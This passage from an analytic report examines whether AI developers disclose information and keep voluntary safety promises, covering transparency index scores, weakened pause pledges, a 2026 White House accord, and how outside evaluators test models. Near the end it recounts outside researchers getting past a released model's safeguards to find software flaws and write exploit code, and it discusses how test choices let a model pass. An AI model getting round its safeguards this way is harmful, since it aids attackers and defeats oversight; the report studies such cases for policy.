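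The score measures openness and is only weak evidence of safety, because a developer would earn the point for publishing its risk tests even if the results were alarming.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information on ten companies and let them contest their scores. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to fill in their own reports, and 14 did. In 2025 they contacted 23 and only seven agreed, so the researchers wrote reports for six others they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average 2025 score by nearly ten points.

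The table gives scores out of 100 for most of the companies. The averages cover every company in each edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
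| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| **Average** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

The 2025 edition came out in December 2025 and was still the latest in early December 2026. It covers models such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced.

### How much of the fall is real

Most of the drop from 58 to 41 comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to 49, only a third of the overall drop. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, whereas the five companies that left the list had averaged more than 60. Among the nine, IBM and Writer rose sharply, while the other seven fell by about 15 points on average.

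The questions changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others harder. For example, a developer could previously earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Harder questions can't explain everything, though, because IBM and Meta faced the same ones. Both companies filled in their own reports in both years and had nearly equal scores in 2024, yet they scored 64 points apart in 2025.

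Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote, partly because a company can reveal facts that no search would find. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains some of its 37-point fall. The same effect inflated the rise in scores between 2023 and 2024. The questions did not change, but companies writing reports for the first time made new information public on an average of 16.6 of them.

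Some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI named its cloud computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that scored 66, stopped publishing the size of its training data. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and disclosed less than before about which behaviours its model was meant to refuse. The evidence points more to sharp cuts in disclosure by a few prominent companies than to a sharp decline across the industry.

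### Who publishes more, and about what

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, as does Amazon. The four companies in this group averaged 68, compared with 30 for companies that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information than most people choosing a chatbot. A bank that builds a model into its own service takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know where the data came from and how the developer tested the model.

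This explanation fits the theory, since companies benefit from disclosure when buyers demand it. However, it rests on four companies, and Amazon scored only 39. One company refused to take part, arguing that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that, like it, sell to other businesses. IBM may also have less to protect. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to train. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about how much they use.

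The five larger developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Companies disclose least about what goes into a model and what happens after its release. On average they earned 15% of the points for describing the size and make-up of their training data, 25% for usage data and 26% for computing power. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Companies scored far higher on rules for acceptable use, at 69%, and on recommended safeguards for other companies that build on the model, at 75%.

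The gap between capability and risk reporting is more relevant to safety. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model. High capability scores attract customers, while worrying risk results might be used as evidence in a lawsuit. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

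Company leaders have since promised more transparency. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company wants to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie proposes that companies start by publishing how much computing power went into training each model, which needs no new institution. In the 2025 Index, only IBM and Writer had done so.

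### Whether a public score changes conduct

When the Index launched, one of its creators, Rishi Bommasani, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve. All six companies that appear in every edition did raise their scores between 2023 and 2024, and Amazon and AI21 Labs, which had been near the bottom, gained most. But all six scored lower in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies agreeing to submit reports dropped from 74% to 30%.

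Asking companies for information clearly led to new disclosures at least once. It's harder to show that the ranking made companies more open in general, since nobody tracked a comparable group that the researchers left alone. The Index's treatment of refusals also weakens the incentive to disclose. In the unraveling argument, customers assume the worst of a company that won't disclose. The Index scored Anthropic and xAI even though they didn't submit reports, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and have no 2025 score.

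A better-known case, which researchers have argued over for two decades, is Los Angeles County's 1998 rule requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade near the entrance. The county introduced it partly because an undercover television report had shown health hazards in local restaurants. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard example of how a simple disclosure rule can protect the public.

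Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, went back to the hospital records with more data and an improved method, and the effect on illness did not hold up. They point to the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history, which hit the south of the state. If illness peaks before a policy begins, the return to normal can look like the policy's success. (Ho is now on the Index's advisory board.)

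In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but conceded that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly only when compared with central and northern California. The fall was not significant compared with the rest of southern California. Restaurants in neighbouring counties, especially chains, may have cleaned up too, but a regional outbreak that faded would produce the same pattern and seems the simpler explanation. California Healthline's *Hospitalizations From Food-Borne Illnesses Decline in Los Angeles County* gives 382 admissions in 1997 and 280 in 2000. Nobody disputes that admissions fell, but the cause is disputed. The case is therefore fair evidence that grades changed how restaurants performed in inspections, but weak evidence that they kept people out of hospital.

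Even so, the grade cards had practical strengths that most AI disclosure lacks. A public inspector had checked the restaurant, and a diner could read the card in a second and compare it with the one next door before choosing where to eat. A system card may run to hundreds of pages, and each developer chooses its own tests. The Index lets readers compare companies, but its scorers check whether a company has published an answer, not whether the answer is true.

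In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) want developers to start by identifying who will read a document and what decision it should inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) They cite Anthropic's threat intelligence reports, which describe how people have misused its models and give governments, security teams and other developers details they can use to spot similar attempts.

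A single letter grade for AI safety would be much easier to use, but it would probably distort what developers work on. Leslie himself warned that health insurers given grades might focus on meeting the criteria even if these weren't the best ones for patients (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Dranove and Jin describe report cards that encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have lowered the hospitals' scores. Narrower facts would be harder to distort, such as whether an outside party tested the released version of a model for a particular danger, and what it found. Only five of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

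### The case for holding something back

Developers give several reasons for withholding information. Google told the Index's researchers that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt that data to alter the model's behaviour, and that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied to 27 of the 100 questions that the information was proprietary. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, are another likely reason for withholding information about data.

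These reasons are stronger for some disclosures than for others. A full description of how a model could help someone make a weapon would endanger people. But eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, explained how they guard against theft of their models, and Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security. The trade-secret argument is strongest for methods that rivals could copy and weaker for the total computing power behind a model, though Google argues that even this becomes revealing when combined with other facts.

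A truthful warning can also speed up the race between AI developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of the problem. In the model, a laboratory that discovers a danger can warn the people who would defend against it. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning also gives a rival reason to think it may be falling behind. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if the rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced one.

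For example, suppose half the laboratories that find a danger are advanced. Giving a warning is worth 7 to any laboratory, minus the cost of preparing it, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If the rival responds to a warning by speeding up, an advanced laboratory loses 6 and a less advanced one loses 2. The rival gains by speeding up only if there is more than a 40% chance that the warning came from an advanced laboratory. By Ding's formulas, 20% of the advanced laboratories and 30% of the others will give a warning, and the rival will speed up after half of the warnings.

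If a government then pays 3.5 for each warning, the two shares rise to 30% and 45%, but the rival responds to three-quarters of the warnings by speeding up. The number of warnings rises by half, and the number of accelerations more than doubles. Ding still finds that voluntary warnings lower the expected risk of an accident if the laboratory gives them only to prevent one. Rewards can undo that result, so a reward for disclosure needs a limit.

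Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing, as Dranove and Jin note of drug companies' studies of side effects. A developer forced to write something could also produce a long document designed to impress. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had grown wordier over the years, partly because the instructions called for more detail and partly because companies now explained at length why they wouldn't answer.

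A partial solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely, but detailed attack scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for companies that report problems early. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report dangers to government but not to competitors, and leave out technical details such as the model's design and training data. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel sharply reduces how often a public warning makes the rival speed up.

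Confidential reporting would address most of the objections about misuse and trade secrets, but customers couldn't reward a careful developer based on a report they never see. The incentive would have to come from those who read the report, such as regulators or auditors, and they could provide it only if they understood the report and could impose consequences for neglect.

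## Do developers keep their voluntary safety promises?

Unlike a system card, which describes work already done, a safety promise covers decisions a developer hasn't faced yet, such as whether to delay a profitable release after a worrying test result. If outsiders could rely on such promises, a developer would have less reason to fear that its rivals were about to cut their testing, and customers could favour the companies that had promised most. But a careless developer can make the same promise as a careful one, unless it would lose something by breaking it.

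AI companies have made safety promises both to governments and in their own safety frameworks, and researchers have checked some of them.

### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

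The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers scored all the answers separately and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30 (83%), ahead of Anthropic on 80% and Google on 77%. Apple came last with four points (13%). Scores also varied widely between the eight commitments.

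| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-team their models, with outside help | 35% |
| Use AI on major social problems and help people understand it | 35% |
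| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The top score is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies got full marks anyway. The eight that did averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives the companies' average score for protecting weights as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, because Palantir is given zero in one and full marks in the other. Either way, this commitment had the lowest average score, and at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking nearly the same of every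 company.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September (69% against 45%). Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business already fitted the commitments better.

These two patterns largely overlap, because six of the seven early signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, below the average for the September group. So signing early probably mattered less than being a large developer with safety staff and a habit of publishing. The Forum may also have helped, because it publishes technical guidance on meeting such commitments.

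### What public documents can prove

These points don't prove whether a company kept its promises. A company may have kept a promise without earning the point, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. It may also have earned a point without keeping the promise, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts and gave credit for a helpful step even if other conduct undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

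The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that had been testing its models for years earned the same point as one that started because the White House asked.

Some promises were too vague for anyone to check. For example, the companies committed to "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use chatbots. They also promised "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anyone can check that promise by reading a programme's rules. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it had kept the promise, but it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so it received no point.

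### "May consider"

Safety frameworks ought to be easier to check, since each company writes its own and can fit it to its models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many leading developers promised to write frameworks, and 12 companies later published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 12 for the non-profit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

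By this standard, a good framework first sets how much risk the company will accept, based on how likely and how severe a harm would be. Its if-then commitments specify measurable warning signs, such as test scores, and require the company to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards aren't working. It also sets out who makes these decisions and who checks them.

The scores, published in December 2025, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting practices their peers already use.

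Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A company that "may consider" a pause can keep its word without pausing. It was often unclear who had the final say, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

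There is a reasonable case for flexible wording, because tests of dangerous abilities are still crude and a rigid rule could force a company to stop work over a flawed test. Stelling and colleagues recognise this, but conclude that the frameworks currently suit companies' internal use better than outside accountability. A company could keep much of its flexibility and still be accountable if it named the person who makes the decisions and promised to publish the reasons for them.

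California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a new reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

### The promise to stop

The most demanding promise in a framework is to stop if a model becomes too dangerous for the available safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), four leading developers have weakened or dropped this promise.

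The Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Five companies answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
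|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals' behaviour. Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also retreated. All four companies had reversed bans on military use of their models.

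The institute campaigns on AI, so it isn't a neutral observer. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The grades also depend on the reviewers' judgement, and both the panel and the indicators changed slightly between editions. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may therefore mean very little. (One sentence in the Index still gives it a C+.) The finding about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues had also found commitments that grew weaker without clear justification, though the two projects share some of their evidence.

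The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in a summary of the Index that it wants to create reputational pressure to offset the profit motive. The grades show little sign of this so far. Of the eight companies in both editions, one received a better grade and four received worse ones. Anthropic kept its C+ and the best mark for its framework, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

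### Why Anthropic changed its pledge

Semafor describes Anthropic's original policy as a commitment to halt the training of any model that crossed a set threshold, unless the company was sure the model was safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that rule in February. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because it had learned about the policy's shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy has sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still included all of these in July.

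Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One executive told Semafor that the company saw little sense in binding itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any developer's safety commitments.

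Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. In the payoff table above, a developer that is careful alone earns 70, the worst result, and if its rival is reckless, its pause may leave the more dangerous company in front. But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the pledge in 2023. A promise to stop matters only when a developer has a strong reason to continue, and competition is the main such reason. If competition justifies dropping the promise, the promise could never have done much to restrain the company.

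Exceptions for rivals' conduct also weaken other developers' promises. Suppose four developers each promise certain safeguards unless a competitor releases a similar model without them. A single company that releases such a model then frees all four from their promises. A promise to stop if the others stop would be more useful, because no developer would have to fall behind to keep it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. According to the Index, however, the pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals don't define what would trigger it, and no company has promised to go first.

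Developers sometimes keep a promise even when it costs them money. The Index recounts that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. But when reporters later pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, since a human made the final decision. Although the public can see a company turn down a contract, the company can't vouch for a promise about how customers use its model if it doesn't know what they did.

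### The Accord

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. All but SpaceX had also signed the 2023 commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

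1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
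4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is more definite than "protecting children", and the government has since added dates. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House said that each would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to announce their plans for internal controls by the same date and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

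These deadlines are for setting up the system, and few, if any, cover its results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, set itself undemanding standards in January and meet every deadline before the auditor had examined any models. Who may serve as auditor is a further difficulty.

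The Accord carries no stated penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this isn't the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump argued that companies should police themselves because their models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord a start, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

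Huang is right that the two goals often coincide, but no one needs an accord when they do. The complexity Trump points to is a reason to give auditors time and access. It also makes self-policing harder to trust, because outsiders would have even more trouble noticing a failure. Zuckerberg's defence is more persuasive. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and a government task force that meets them to set dates is a form of monitoring that the 2023 commitments lacked. Bills in Congress might add penalties, though Trump opposes federal legislation.

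### The chemical industry's promise

It's too early to know whether the Accord will change how developers behave, but the chemical industry tried something similar. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. A few years later, the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. The association had no explicit penalties for members that broke this promise.

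*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

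The industry may still have improved, since public emissions data put pressure on members and non-members alike, and the programme may have encouraged some non-members to clean up. But King and Lenox's study shows why the high scores of Frontier Model Forum members are weak evidence that belonging to the Forum makes a company safer. Wang and colleagues compared companies at one point in time, and the members may have been better before they joined. To find out what membership achieves, researchers have to follow both groups over several years, as King and Lenox did.

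Nobody could repeat their study for the Accord today. Tonnes of toxic chemicals are a rough measure of harm, but they can be compared between factories, whereas developers publish different safety tests and choose which results to report. The Accord also has only six signatories, and there are few similar companies to compare them with.

### When a promise binds

Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that fails a particular safety test, and one does. Releasing it on time would earn an extra $200 million. As with fines, a developer that cares only about money will keep its promise if

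(chance that outsiders find out) × (chance that they agree it broke its word) × (loss if they do) > gain from breaking it.

If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, and then only a 50% chance of calling it a breach because the wording is loose, the loss would have to exceed $2 billion. Wording that leaves no doubt about what counts as a breach halves that to $1 billion. If an auditor then raises the chance of discovery to 80%, a loss of just over $250 million is enough. A deadline also matters, because without one a company can always say it is still working on what it promised.

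The promises in this section differ in how well they meet these conditions and in how much they ask of the developer.

| Promise | Can outsiders tell whether the company kept it? | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| "Protecting children" (2023) | Hardly, since many different steps could count | Whatever the company chooses |
| Cover AI in an existing bug bounty (2023) | Yes, from the programme's rules | Small |
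| Stop training a model that isn't safe enough (Anthropic's old policy) | Partly, but much depends on the company's own tests | Possibly its place in the race |
| Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (the Accord) | Yes, if the company names the auditor | Small |
| Fix the problems that auditors find (the Accord) | Only if they can see the findings | Possibly a late release |

Promises that might require a developer to sacrifice something are hard for outsiders to check, and the easily checked ones are easy to keep. This is probably deliberate, since a company that expects to need an exception has good reason to leave room for one. A high rate of kept promises would therefore be poor evidence of safety, because the companies might have kept only the easy ones.

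A developer that wanted outsiders to believe a costly promise could attach a penalty for breaking it. For example, it might promise to publish, by 30 June 2027, the auditor's conclusions on every model it sells, and let business customers cancel their contracts without charge if it missed the date. This would make the developer vulnerable to its customers, as O'Neill's shop is when it accepts returns without question. A developer that expected a bad audit would have a strong reason not to offer these terms, which would carry little risk for one that expected a good audit.

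## Do safety evaluations change what developers do?

The strictest promises in a safety framework take effect only after a bad test result. If a model stays below the danger level, the developer can release it as planned. The developer therefore has a strong interest in the result, and it usually designs the test, runs it and decides what to publish.

A developer also has some reason to want an accurate result, because releasing a dangerous model can be expensive. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its newest product for almost three weeks after another company's researchers got around the safeguards. Whether testing makes a developer more careful depends on which of these interests is stronger, which can vary between stages of the process.

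### Seven decisions

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the opening section, is almost ready for release. Its developer first has to name a harm to test for, such as an attack that shuts down a bank's computers. Senior staff usually choose these harms when they write the safety framework. Leaving one out saves money, because the developer doesn't have to test for it and it can't delay the launch.

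Specialists then choose a capability that would enable the harm, such as finding a flaw in banking software and writing code that exploits it. If they instead chose the ability to carry out the whole attack without human help, Heron would pass the evaluation for longer, even if it could already do most of a criminal's work.

Next they build a test, say 50 programs with known flaws on a network cut off from the internet. Heron's score will depend on the tools and the number of attempts they allow it. A determined criminal would give it plenty of both, so a team that allows less will spend less but get a lower score than the criminal would.

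The company's leaders set the threshold at which Heron needs extra safeguards, which might be breaking into 20 of the 50 programs. They could postpone the expense of those safeguards by choosing a threshold of 30 instead, or by raising the threshold after Heron scored 24.

The staff who run the test know the launch date and may be under pressure to finish before it. The leaders then decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. A score of 15 lets them launch on time. Finally, the company decides what to publish, and a low score will please customers, investors and regulators.

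An outside evaluator who only runs the test has little influence if the company has already chosen the test and the threshold. Even when the threshold is fixed, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could take over AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

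### What outside testers can do

The terms of an evaluation can limit what evaluators see and publish, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

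On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for evaluators, under which a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

Three weeks later, METR published its first findings under the new arrangement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know it is missing, which they might never have learned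 under a veto.

METR has also published unfavourable reviews. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence of the overall risk. Such a finding can embarrass a developer, but METR can't stop it from releasing a model.

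Government testers can have the same weakness. The UK AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

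The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that the agreements also cover testing after release.

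An executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a separate process for testing models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

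| Tester | Access | Time | Publication | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Full | Until a launch date the company sets | The company chooses | Yes, if its leaders agree |
| METR, at Anthropic since October 2026 | Like an employee's | Ongoing | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact confidential facts | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer offers | Some weeks before launch, for Fable 5 | Publishes some findings | None |
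| US agencies, under the June order | Covered models, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Classified tests, with results shared "as appropriate" | None under the order |

The last entry needs a qualification, because the US government has other powers, and ten days after the order it used one of them.

### Releases that testing delayed or limited

The first big case of 2026 was Anthropic's own decision to restrict a model. On 7 April it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had no plans to release to the public, as CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. The model had shown such advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible. The company instead gave access to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before other developers built something similar. The restriction cost Anthropic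 sales but also advertised the model's power.

The discovery probably changed how Anthropic spent its money, too. In the month before launching Fable 5, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests but also block many harmless ones.

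Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners. By then the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

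Three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

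The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June.

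The state therefore halted a release, but it acted on a finding it received after the launch, which weeks of official testing had not prevented. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the state also penalised one company for something its rivals' models could do. The penalty did get a quick response, but developers can only prepare for a penalty if they know what will trigger it, and neither government nor industry had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

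When OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the release while the administration worked out how to test new models (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards and strengthening them. On 26 June it gave the model to only about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The government approved access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

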